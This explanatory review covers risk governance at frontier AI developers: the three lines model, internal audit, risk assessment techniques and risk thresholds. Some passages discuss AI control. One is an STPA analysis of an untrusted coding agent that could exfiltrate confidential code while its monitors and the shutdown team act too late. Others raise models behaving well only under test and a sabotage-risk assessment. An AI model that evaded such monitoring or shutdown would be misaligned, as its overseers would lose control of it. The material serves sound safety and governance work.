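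The second line consists of the legal and compliance team and a risk management team under a chief risk officer. It writes policies, trains staff, and advises on matters such as how to test for dangerous capabilities. It also monitors the first line using metrics such as the number of incidents.

The boundary between the first and second lines is hard to draw. Lawyers belong to the second line if they only advise, but to the first if they make decisions. A company's safety, ethics and policy teams could also do second-line work, but Schuett thought companies should arguably not give it to them, because such teams rarely see risk management as their responsibility. But at a frontier lab, those teams probably include many of the people best able to challenge the researchers.

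The third line is an internal audit team under a chief audit executive. Its members would interview researchers, attend development meetings, and look for flaws in the company's safety policies. They could also hire a "red team" of outsiders to try to make the model misbehave, to see whether the first two lines had missed anything. Large technology companies already had internal audit teams, but these often neglected AI's risks to society, so Schuett urged the companies to "bring AI to internal audit". Smaller labs usually had no such team and needed to "bring internal audit to AI".

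The board would then receive reports from three groups. Product and research executives would report the risks they had found and what they had done about them, typically in a risk register, a list of each risk and its status. The chief risk officer would report to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Internal audit would tell the audit committee where the other two had fallen short.

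Schuett expected the three lines model to reduce risk in three ways. It would reveal gaps, such as a risk that two teams each believe the other is handling. It would expose practices that look good on paper but don't work, which he considered one of the best arguments for the model. And it would give the board the information it needs to use its powers, such as replacing a chief executive who keeps putting profit ahead of safety.

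He also considered the objection that AI companies rarely leave gaps in risk coverage, or leave them only around minor risks. He pointed to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of accidents and misuse that includes several cases rated moderate or severe. He thought it plausible that such gaps had contributed to some of these cases, but conceded that no public data could settle the question.

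### A skipped test

A hypothetical case shows what each line adds. A developer has promised to test whether each new model can help someone break into computer networks before releasing the model. The test takes three weeks, but the launch is two weeks away. The research lead skips the test and writes "low risk, based on results for the previous model" in the risk register, and the launch goes ahead on time.

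In the first line, the person responsible for running the test also had the strongest reason not to run it. The executive above her could have postponed the launch, but his performance also depended on meeting the date.

The risk team in the second line should know which tests the company requires. If it asks to see the results, it will discover that there are none and can object before the launch, but if it only reads the register, it will see a completed entry. Schuett lists among the model's known weaknesses that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

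Internal auditors pick a sample of recent releases, list the tests that company policy required for each, and ask for the computer logs. When one log is missing, they interview the research lead and learn about the deadline. They then tell the audit committee that the company released a model without a required test and that the register did not show this. The board can order the test, restrict access to the model in the meantime, and ask why the risk team did not notice.

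By the time internal audit reports a finding, the AI model may have been in public use for months. Schuett draws throughout on a 2018 study of the three lines by Davies and Zhivitskaya, which found that people in other industries often think internal audit intervenes too late. Directors may also read the finding and do nothing, because internal audit can inform them of a problem but cannot make them care more about testing than about the launch.

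### The case for internal audit

Schuett wrote a separate paper on the third line, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), and revised it in 2024 for *Risk Analysis*. He defined internal audit as a permanent team that is independent of senior management and answers to the board, and distinguished it from other audits that a company's own staff carry out.

Much of internal audit's work would concern model evaluations, the tests developers use to find out what a model can do. Developers may fail to test for some capabilities, and test results may not predict how the model behaves in use. The people who build a model often also test it, at least during training, and they want to release it. Most tests also show what a model does but not why, which would be a serious weakness if models learned to behave well only when tested. Schuett wanted auditors to question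 the choice of tests and challenge convenient interpretations of the results.

He also wanted them to check whether developers follow their frontier safety frameworks. When he wrote, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contained commitments to pause if safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. Because a pause would be extremely costly, staff have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate.

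Schuett used OpenAI as an example of why a board needs to be informed. Its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and soon had to resign themselves. They reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Schuett treated the episode as a warning, but admitted it was difficult to tell what internal audit would have changed. He also suggested that auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers, which is not one of their usual roles.

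Schuett named three limitations of internal audit. Its value depends on people who understand both auditing and AI, and there are few of them. Senior managers find informal ways to influence it. It also slows a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and risk assessment before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thought internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in the company's methods and delayed the release by further weeks or months, but he considered such a delay to be in society's interest.

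### What 51 experts thought

Schuett, Dreksler and five GovAI colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, surveyed experts between 26 April and 8 May 2023 on 50 things that "AGI labs" should do. They used the term for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. They invited 92 experts from these companies, universities, think tanks and elsewhere, and 51 (55.4 per cent) answered.

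One statement was that AGI labs should have an internal audit team, independent of senior management, that reports directly to the board. Of the 51 respondents, 44 (86 per cent) agreed, 26 strongly and 18 somewhat, and three disagreed.

Respondents agreed with nearly everything, so their support for internal audit is less impressive than it sounds. The average level of agreement across the 50 statements was 85.2 per cent, and internal audit ranked 36th by strength of support. Staff of AI companies also supported it less than academics did, with average scores of 1.12 and 1.73 on a scale from −2 to 2, although they were more supportive than academics across the whole list. The sample was too small for Schuett and colleagues to find a significant difference between the groups on any single statement, so the gap may be due to chance. It may also be because company staff are the people the auditors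 would audit.

The sample leaned heavily towards the AGI safety and governance community. The authors chose people with a record in that field and acknowledged that they had probably favoured people they knew. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind. Hadfield and Dafoe were on the list, but nobody on it gave an affiliation in banking or auditing. The authors recommended that future surveys include safety engineers and people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They had not asked respondents to explain their answers, and they suspected that the abstract wording had increased agreement.

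The corporate vocabulary seems to have been new to many of these experts. A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" when the survey asked whether labs should adopt "enterprise risk management", the general name for managing all of an organisation's risks together. This was the highest share for any statement, and the authors concluded that many respondents did not know what enterprise risk management was. One respondent, however, knew the three lines model well enough to propose it when the survey asked what was missing.

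Two of the named respondents, Jess Whittlestone and James Ginns, worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Ginns had also commented on Schuett's three lines paper. In 2024 the centre argued for stronger risk governance in *Transforming risk governance at frontier AI companies*.

### A design for the audit team

Schuett had left open how a developer should set up an audit team and what the team would do day to day. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) examined the options in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They wrote the paper for a programme of Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and hoped to inform guidance on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing their own risk management.

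They divided the possible scope into three levels. A model audit would examine whether capability tests reflect what the model can really do and whether filters block harmful answers. A system audit would examine the controls around the model, such as access, monitoring and protection against theft. A governance audit would examine whether the right people approve each release, with the right information. In the invented case, a governance audit would reveal that the company skipped the test, while a model audit would check whether the test was any good.

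Audits of a model require the scarcest experts, and their findings go out of date fastest because people keep discovering new ways around the model's safeguards. Governance audits are cheap and their findings last longer, but they can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents in 2017, when attackers exploited a known software weakness it had not patched.

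The choice of audit staff affects both independence and security. A company's own employees know how it works and can examine secret material without taking it outside, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. Employees who come from a safety team may also audit controls they helped design, unless the company imposes a waiting period. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs access to the secret material and may want to sell the developer other services. Gomez and colleagues thought the most flexible option was a mixture, in which a permanent chief audit executive inside the company brings in specialists for particular audits. A developer need not start with this mixture. The British bank Monzo, for example, moved from a fully outsourced audit function to a largely in-house one between 2018 and 2024.

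Professional standards entitle internal auditors to see everything they need. At a frontier developer, that could include model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and their theft could be catastrophic. Gomez and colleagues therefore distinguished four kinds of information by sensitivity. In the skipped-test case, organisation charts and policies would show who had to approve the release. Written procedures would show how to run the test, interviews would reveal the deadline, and technical logs would show that nobody ran the test. Auditors could inspect the most sensitive material in monitored rooms or for a limited time. OpenAI made a similar arrangement with Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, giving it restricted access to the internal reasoning of two models. Where auditors cannot see technical evidence, they should state that they offer only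 limited assurance.

Timing is harder to solve. Companies usually audit their high-risk areas once a year, but major AI models come out about every 110 days, according to a figure Gomez and colleagues cite. If a company skips a test at a random point in the year, an annual audit will detect this six months later on average, after one or two more major releases. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, which fits between releases but not into the last two weeks before one. Gomez and colleagues also discuss continuous auditing, in which software checks controls automatically. This requires expensive infrastructure and someone to audit the software, but it would work well for skipped tests because a program could compare the required tests with the logs and raise an alarm the same day.

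### The record in banking

Banks have used the three lines model for two decades, so their experience should help show whether it works. Schuett counted the model's failure to prevent past crises and scandals as weak evidence against it, and added that companies may have implemented it poorly. Widespread failures of risk management helped cause the financial crisis of 2007–2008, but the crisis is a poor test of the model because many risk professionals heard of it only afterwards, when regulators began to recommend it.

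The three lines model then became very popular. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Companies may have adopted it because it works, or because they copy one another and do what regulators recommend.

Critics in finance have described how the three lines model fails. Arndorfer and Minto argued in 2015 that first-line staff have incentives to put profit before risk, that the second line is too close to them and often lacks the skill to challenge them, and that the quality of internal audit depends on the individuals who do it. All of this applies to AI companies, where the shortage of skill may be worse because the people who build the models have so much of the expertise. Another common complaint is that the model creates a false sense of security. As Davies and Zhivitskaya put it, "when there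 are several people in charge—no one really is". In the skipped-test case, each line may be less careful because it expects the other two to catch the problem.

Schuett replied that these criticisms deserve attention but do not discredit the model as a whole, and that its users have improved it over the years. He was not persuaded by the alternatives, which add further lines and are much less popular. But Arndorfer and Minto's fourth line consists of supervisory authorities and external auditors, and this is where AI companies least resemble banks. A bank's supervisor expects it to have internal audit and can act if the auditors are ineffective. An AI company that adopted the three lines in 2023 would have done so voluntarily, with nobody outside the company to notice if it later let them lapse. Schuett accepted much of this in his paper on internal audit, where he wrote that society should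 not rely on voluntary adoption and would eventually need regulation.

There is almost no direct evidence that the model reduces harm, and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it helps organisations reduce risk. He did find some research on internal audit alone, including a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany. It suggested that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. However, the sample was very small, and the survey measured perceived risk, not accidents prevented.

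Schuett offered three reasons for the gap in the evidence. Researchers cannot run randomised trials on how companies organise themselves, every company implements the model differently, and scholars may prefer to study profits. He concluded that AI companies should ask how to implement the model effectively instead of whether it is effective. This is sensible advice for a manager, but it makes the model hard to refute, since its defenders can blame any failure on poor implementation. Schuett acknowledged that his own case often relied on "abstract plausibility considerations". That is probably enough for a developer to try internal audit, which requires some extra staff and causes some delay, but a regulator would need stronger evidence before relaxing its own checks on a company that has formally adopted the model.

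### Whether any frontier developer has one

In 2023, Schuett and his survey co-authors found no public evidence that any AGI lab had an internal audit team, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. In the 2024 revision of his internal audit paper, Schuett still wrote that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function, though he acknowledged that companies might not disclose such a team or might call it something else.

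His three lines paper complicates that statement by noting that all the big technology companies, including Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, seemed to have internal audit. Google DeepMind is therefore part of a company that employs internal auditors, but there is no public evidence that they examine the dangers of frontier models as well as the company's business risks.

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still saw little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance as a whole, or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Developers mostly commissioned outside tests of particular capabilities and obtained security certificates. Anthropic came closer to such a check in 2025, when it assessed the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. An internal stress-testing team and METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities,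 both reviewed the report. METR used interviews, written answers and a checklist of the report's assumptions, and identified where the evidence was strong and where it was limited. Auditors do this kind of work, but the review covered a single report on one kind of risk, whereas internal audit is a standing function that reports to the board on all kinds.

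## Risk assessment techniques and risk thresholds, from 2023

The three lines model sets out who in a company should find, judge and check risks, but those people also need a method. To fill in a risk register, they have to work out what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how harmful it would be, and decide whether the company can accept the risk. Other industries have techniques for each of these tasks. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum reviewed several of them for catastrophic risks from AI in 2017, and other researchers examined such techniques more broadly in 2022 and 2023.

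### A vocabulary for AI researchers

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) for scientists who work on AI safety. The paper is about existential risks, or x-risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's potential. They thought the literature on x-risks lacked a grounded discussion of risk, and they offered terms from safety engineering.

Their central tool is an equation:

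risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The multiplication signs in the formula only indicate that hazard, exposure and vulnerability interact, so nobody can use it to calculate risk. A chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, reduce exposure by building far from the nearest town, and reduce vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. Hendrycks and Mazeika sorted AI safety research in the same way. Alignment research, for example, reduces the hazard by making a system less likely to pursue harmful goals.

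A longer version of the equation divides the result by people's ability to cope. If nobody could recover from losing control of an AI system, that ability is zero and the risk is infinite. This shows why Hendrycks and Mazeika treated existential risks as a special case, but it can't be used to rank two such risks, because both are infinite.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also borrowed a measure of reliability. A system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) "nines", so 90 per cent reliability is one nine and 99.99 per cent is four. If the chance of an existential catastrophe were 1 per cent each year, humanity would last another 100 years on average. One more nine would lower the chance to 0.1 per cent and raise the average to 1,000 years. Most industries have a level of reliability that is good enough, but they argued that no level is good enough where a single failure would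 be final.

"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" introduces the X-Risk Sheet, which helps researchers analyse how their own safety papers relate to existential risk. The sheet is not designed to help a company decide whether to release a model.

### Ten techniques from other industries

Koessler and Schuett (2023) wrote *Risk assessment at AGI companies* for those companies. They collected over 100 techniques, starting with IEC 31010, an international standard that lists common risk assessment techniques, and then looking for more in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories.

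They dropped techniques that cover only risks to a business or neglect rare disasters, along with most techniques for hardware failure. They also dropped techniques for keeping people reliable at routine tasks, because no routine task at an AI company seemed able to cause a catastrophe if done badly. Among the rest, they favoured techniques that can handle complicated interactions, combine different people's views, or clarify what might happen in future. They preferred qualitative techniques because the probabilities are hard to estimate, but thought companies should at least try to quantify the risks.

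Ten techniques remained. Koessler and Schuett graded their advice on each, from "encouraged" to "strongly recommended".

| Step | Technique | What the analysts do | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Scenario analysis | Develop several possible futures and look for the risks in each | Recommended |
| Identify risks | Fishbone method | Start from a bad event and keep asking how it might happen | Recommended |
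| Identify risks | Typologies and taxonomies | Sort known risks into categories and look for gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Analyse risks | Causal mapping | Draw how events influence one another | Recommended |
| Analyse risks | Delphi technique | Collect expert forecasts, share the reasoning anonymously, let the experts revise | Strongly recommended |
| Analyse risks | Cross-impact analysis | Ask how likely each event is if each of the others happens | Encouraged |
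| Analyse risks | Bow tie analysis | Map the causes, consequences and safeguards around one event | Recommended |
| Analyse risks | System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | Look for ways in which a system's controls could become unsafe | Encouraged |
| Evaluate risks | Checklists | Answer set questions before a recurring decision | Encouraged |
| Evaluate risks | Risk matrices | Rank risks by likelihood and consequence | Strongly recommended |

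Koessler and Schuett's list reflects what other industries use, and there is little evidence that these techniques work. They found only one study of the Delphi technique's long-term accuracy, in which participants forecast the future of the American mental health profession over 30 years and were right about 14 of 18 scenarios. They found no empirical study of the accuracy of cross-impact analysis.

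The risk matrix, which Koessler and Schuett strongly recommended, has a serious flaw, because a risk's rating depends on how broadly the company defines it. Suppose a company rates "criminals use our model for fraud" as a frequent risk. If it splits this risk into twelve kinds of fraud, each is rarer and moves down the matrix, perhaps out of the band that requires action, although the total amount of fraud is the same. Koessler and Schuett therefore told companies to describe all risks at a similar level of detail.

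Koessler and Schuett advised using several techniques on any difficult question, and assessing risk before training a model as well as before releasing it. Companies might also need to hire experienced risk analysts. They expected risk managers in other fields to find all ten techniques obvious, and said that companies would still need tests designed for AI.

### A bow tie around one event

Bow tie analysis is among the simplest of the ten techniques. Analysts write an unwanted event in the middle of a page, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They draw lines from the causes to the event and from the event to the consequences, forming the shape of a bow tie. They then mark the barriers on each line, which prevent the event on the left side and limit its damage on the right.

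One of Koessler and Schuett's examples concerns rate limits, which are caps that AI companies set on the number of requests each customer's software can send to a model through an interface called an API. The event in the middle is a customer getting around that cap.

A customer might do this by opening several accounts, stealing another customer's access key, or using one key on several devices at once. These are the causes on the left. The barriers in front of them include authentication, a cap for each internet address, and a limit on how many devices can share a key. One consequence on the right is that the customer collects enough of the model's answers to train a rival model. The barriers there are automatic alerts for unusual use, human review, and suspension of the account.

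More detailed bow ties also show what could weaken each barrier and what keeps it working, such as maintenance or audits. A line with no barrier on it is a gap. If the company verifies identity only when a customer opens an account, for instance, no barrier stops someone with a stolen key.

Each line in the bow tie diagram is a simple chain, so the diagram cannot show how the barriers affect one another. For example, if one small team handles the alerts, the reviews and the suspensions, the diagram still shows three barriers, even though one busy weekend could disable them all.

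### STPA, from aircraft brakes to AI agents

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for hazards in the interactions between a system's parts. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas's 2018 handbook on the technique starts from the idea that an accident can happen even if no single part has failed. Some system-safety specialists, including Roel Dobbe and Heidy Khlaaf, had already argued that this approach suits AI better than older techniques.

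Koessler and Schuett explain STPA with the handbook's example of an aircraft's wheel brakes. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or damage to the aircraft, and then the hazards. STPA defines a hazard as a state of the system, such as an aircraft leaving its runway, that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions.

Next, they draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The pilots can brake by hand or use the autobrake. The autobrake and the hydraulic controller act on the wheels, and sensors report wheel speed.

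The third stage is to ask how each command could be unsafe. There are four possibilities: nobody gives the command when it is needed, someone gives it when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. One "unsafe control action" in the example is that the pilots don't brake by hand during a landing when the autobrake brakes too little or not at all.

Finally, the analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could happen. In one, the reported wheel speed briefly falls to zero while the anti-skid system is working, so both automatic controllers act on wrong information about what the aircraft is doing. An engineer who looked only for broken parts could miss this, because the sensors may be working correctly.

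*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a scenario in which an AI company lets an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, work on its confidential code. The company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent, so other AI models monitor it, a person inspects suspicious work, and a team can shut the agent down. Mylius concentrated on one loss, the theft of the company's intellectual property.

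The team's power to shut the agent down illustrates the four questions. The team might fail to use it while the agent is sending confidential data out of the company, shut the agent down when nothing is wrong, act too late, or leave the agent off for longer than necessary. A group discussing the danger in a meeting would surely think of the first case but might miss the third. The third is more awkward for the company, because it loses the data despite having every safeguard in place. Mylius then explored that case, along with one in which human inspectors wrongly approve harmful work.

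Mylius concluded that STPA can find causes that developers may miss with the unstructured methods mentioned in their safety frameworks, namely workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts. None of the frameworks described a systematic way to identify hazards. His evidence is one analyst's study of one scenario. Koessler and Schuett were more cautious, reporting that STPA's inventors say it finds more causes than other techniques, while other specialists think it may just find different ones. Either would be a good reason to use STPA to check a developer's existing analysis, which is one of the uses Mylius suggested.

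STPA takes time to learn and apply, so Koessler and Schuett advised starting with bow ties. But the time required need not be prohibitive. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that had probably contributed to at least four major incidents.

In Mylius's scenario, a company's staff oversee dangerous AI systems, and one AI system has to keep another in check. This also weakens two of Koessler and Schuett's exclusions. Two years earlier, they had said that companies should reconsider the techniques for human reliability in the first situation and the techniques for hardware in the second.

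### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

STPA lists things that could go wrong but doesn't show whether the remaining risk is low enough to accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies and regulators decide in advance how much risk is acceptable.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Under a hypothetical risk threshold, releasing a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points. A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. When a model reaches it, the developer must add safeguards or stop.

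Developers have mostly chosen capability thresholds because they can test what a model does, even if the tests are imperfect. But the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well their targets can defend themselves. Koessler and colleagues thought companies had mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, without asking how likely this was. Ignoring likelihood can make a capability threshold too strict. It can also make thresholds inconsistent, since a company might unknowingly accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Risk thresholds can measure both risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths.

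Risk thresholds make it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after it has seen the estimate. But they also strengthen the company's existing incentive to keep the estimate low. Koessler and colleagues suggested breaking a scenario into steps and asking different people to estimate each one, so that nobody can aim for a particular total.

Whoever sets a limit also has to decide which risks it covers. American regulators used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total. If an AI regulator split risks into more categories and kept the same limit for each, it would allow more total risk without saying so.

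For misuse, Koessler and colleagues usually preferred to count only the risk that the AI system adds. The increase should be an absolute number, because 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks is much worse than 5 per cent more deaths from sharks. The right baseline for comparison is less clear. If each company compares its model with those it expects from competitors, every release appears to add almost no risk, and all of the companies can behave recklessly.

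Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries, but those limits vary widely. One survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

### A British limit and an invented attack

Under HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single industrial installation is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. Burnup and Smith, two British risk consultants, point out that HSE sets clear boundaries for the risk to an individual but gives only guidance on the risk to groups, so the figure is not a rigid rule. When HSE estimated the risk around some 1,400 major hazard sites, about 50 were over the limit.

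HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where a major accident is possible, divides risk into three regions. Above the limit, the operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. In the region below it, the operator must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. In the lowest region, following up-to-date good practice may be enough.

Suppose a regulator applied the limit of 1 in 5,000 to an AI model that criminals might use to attack chemical plants. All the following estimates are invented. Each year, 20 groups try to use the model in this way, and one in ten gets past its safeguards. One in 100 of those groups then breaks into a plant's control system, and one in 200 break-ins causes an accident that kills at least 50 people. The expected frequency is:

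20 × 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/200 = 1/10,000 a year

This is half the limit, so the developer may release the model if it can show that further safeguards would be grossly disproportionate. But if the safeguards are worse than the testers thought and every group gets past them, the second number rises from 1/10 to 1 and the result becomes 1 in 1,000 a year, which is five times the limit. If only one group in 100 gets past, the result is 1 in 100,000. A tenfold error in any of the other numbers would change the result by as much, and nobody knows within a factor of ten how many groups will try.

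The estimate also changes if it counts only the risk the model adds. If one group in 500 could have broken in without the model, the third number falls from 1/100 to 1/125 (1/100 − 1/500), and the result is 1 in 12,500.

The limit also may not suit AI models. HSE meant it for a single site, and if all 1,400 British sites ran exactly at the limit, the country could expect such an accident every three and a half years. A regulator would have to decide whether a model used worldwide counts as one installation or as an entire industry.

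Koessler and colleagues wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions but not yet determine them, because the risk estimates are so unreliable. They mainly wanted companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company would estimate the capability level at which a model's risk would exceed the risk threshold, weigh this against expert judgement and principles of safe design, and then rely mostly on its capability tests. It could also compare a model's estimated risk with the risk threshold directly. An estimate above the threshold might oblige the company to inform its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, but would not automatically stop the release. Risk thresholds could have more influence on decisions if the estimates became more reliable.

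### SaferAI's framework

SaferAI, a French non-profit, wanted risk limits to bind developers more tightly. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) complained in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that developers' safety frameworks generally neither built on nor cited the risk management literature.

Their own framework starts with a "risk tolerance", a level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. They thought regulators should set this level through a democratic process, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does for aircraft. The FAA requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. They thought developers should publish their own figure until regulators set one for AI.

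The developer then translates the tolerance into two measurable indicators. A "key risk indicator" is a sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A "key control indicator" shows how well a safeguard works, such as how often users get round the model's refusals. If the risk indicator passes a set threshold, the control indicator must reach a threshold of its own. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, if a model solves 60 per cent of the cybersecurity tasks in Cybench, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent.

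Any two of risk tolerance, model capability and level of control determine the third. A developer with a fixed risk tolerance and mediocre security can calculate how capable its model is allowed to be. Campos and colleagues thought this was the usual situation, because few safeguards exist against the worst risks. A developer that cannot reach the required level of control must pause development. They wanted developers to do most of this work before the final training run, to keep commercial pressure out of the decision.

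The framework depends on knowing what risk a score of 60 per cent on Cybench corresponds to, and Campos and colleagues admitted that current methods cannot establish such links well. They pointed to nuclear power and aviation, where engineers combine fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes, with event trees, which work forwards from a first mishap to its possible consequences. Koessler and Schuett had thought that these trees alone might be too simple for catastrophic risks from AI, because they reduce complex social and technical causes to yes-or-no events.

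### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

SaferAI tried to fill this gap with two papers in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Malcolm Murray and Siméon Campos, who worked on both papers, had commented on Koessler and Schuett's review two years earlier.

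For each kind of attack, they first estimated the damage without AI:

yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They then estimated how AI changes each factor. In a hypothetical case, 50 groups each attack four times a year, succeed 5 per cent of the time and cause $2 million of damage per success, for a total of $20 million a year. AI raises the number of groups to 60, the attempts to six, the success rate to 8 per cent and the damage to $2.5 million. Together, these modest increases raise the annual total to $72 million.

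To estimate AI's effect, Murray and colleagues recruited nine cybersecurity specialists for a modified Delphi study of one of the nine attacks. The specialists looked at AI systems' performance on the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks and estimated what an attacker could do with a system at that level. They gave a central value and a range, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator, and then estimated again. To get more estimates, the researchers also had language models act as experts, and a human specialist checked the models' estimates for implausible values.

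A computer then combined the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each factor from the expert's range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. Suppose that, in the chemical plant example, an expert is 90 per cent sure that each of the four numbers is right to within a factor of ten. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median result is still 1 in 10,000 a year, but about 40 per cent of the results are above HSE's limit. The average is about 1 in 200, because a few very high results raise it. The model therefore passes if the regulator uses the median but fails by a wide margin if it uses the average.

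Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI systems at the time increased total risk in seven of the nine cases they modeled. No single factor accounted for most of the increase, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

The experts' estimates varied far more on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than on the chance of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. They also diverged more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are weakest for the most capable systems. The language models gave probabilities similar to the human experts' but often much lower quantities, and their answers expressed more certainty. Agreement among the models is therefore poor evidence that an estimate is right. Murray and colleagues advised against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

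Other researchers have avoided that degree of precision. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) that places likelihood and severity in bands, each spanning orders of magnitude. A band is easier to defend than a single number, but when a risk threshold falls inside the band, assessors can't tell whether the risk exceeds it.

### The objection that the numbers are guesses

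An aviation regulator can compare an estimated failure rate with the record of millions of flights. Frontier AI has no comparable record, so risk estimates come mostly from expert opinion. An obvious objection is that a number calculated from several guesses is still a guess, even if it looks more scientific. Koessler and colleagues called the difficulty of estimation the main limitation of risk thresholds, and worried that a company could use the uncertainty to get whatever result it wanted. Estimation was still a problem in 2026, when *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* described unsolved problems at each step of risk management.

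Koessler and colleagues replied that companies already decide how much risk is acceptable every time they release a model. Campos and colleagues made the same point about safeguards, which imply a risk tolerance that outsiders can't see. A developer that sets a capability threshold at 60 per cent on Cybench instead of 40 is making assumptions about how many attackers would use such a model and what they could do with it. Those assumptions are as much guesswork as the numbers in a risk model, and nobody outside the company can challenge them.

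This argument is a good reply to the claim that capability thresholds avoid guesswork, but it doesn't show that companies will make better decisions once they write their guesses down. A board that sees "1 in 10,000" may trust the figure more than it should, whereas "the model passed its tests" is at least not presented as a measure of the danger. Numerical estimates are easier to justify if people use them to find out where they disagree, which is why Murray and colleagues published theirs.

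Their experts disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and a developer can't learn much about these by testing its model. Governments have intelligence about who wants to attack and which targets are vulnerable, while companies know what their models can do and how customers use them. A developer working alone would therefore struggle to estimate the risk of its own model, even with good tests.

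Cybercrime happens often enough that predictions about it can be checked against actual losses. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage by ten and losses barely change in the following years, Murray and colleagues can find the mistake. For biological weapons, the lack of recent attacks only sets an upper bound on the risk, and loss of control over AI has no past frequency to compare with.

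## Paid studies of lessons from other industries, from 2023

Older industries have long accident records, which frontier AI lacks. From 2023, several organisations paid people to study how those industries came to adopt safety rules and which rules AI developers or governments could copy.

### Karnofsky's call

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, announced one such project on 26 May 2023 in *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards*. He wanted studies of standards that protect the public, workers, animals or the environment. He was less interested in standards that make products compatible or assure customers of their quality, because companies already have a commercial reason to adopt those.

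Karnofsky hoped that AI safety standards would develop in stages. First, perhaps a non-profit or a government agency would publish a standard calling on companies to test for a dangerous ability and to hold a model back until certain safeguards were in place. Some companies would adopt it because they agreed with it, and others because they wanted good publicity, faced pressure from staff and customers, or expected regulation anyway. Companies that had publicly promised to follow the standard would be embarrassed to break that promise. Governments could later turn the standard into law. Karnofsky knew of industries where this had happened with voluntary standards, but he had the impression that standards often take a very long time to spread, and he hoped to speed up the process for AI.

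He asked authors to first describe exactly how a standard works, then explain its origins, including whether it prevented accidents or was written after they had happened. He also wanted to know who drafts the standard and how much say companies and activists have. He was especially curious about who does the audits, how much they get to see, and how they avoid being fooled. Other questions covered what compliance costs, what happens to a company that stops complying, and whether there is any evidence that the standard works. A study could run to 50 pages, but readers had to be able to get the main findings from one to three pages.

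Open Philanthropy funded the studies. Karnofsky offered at least $75 an hour, normally for up to 50 hours per study. Authors did not have to be experts in the industry they studied. They could read, interview people who knew the industry, and use language models, though he warned that the models were sometimes wrong.

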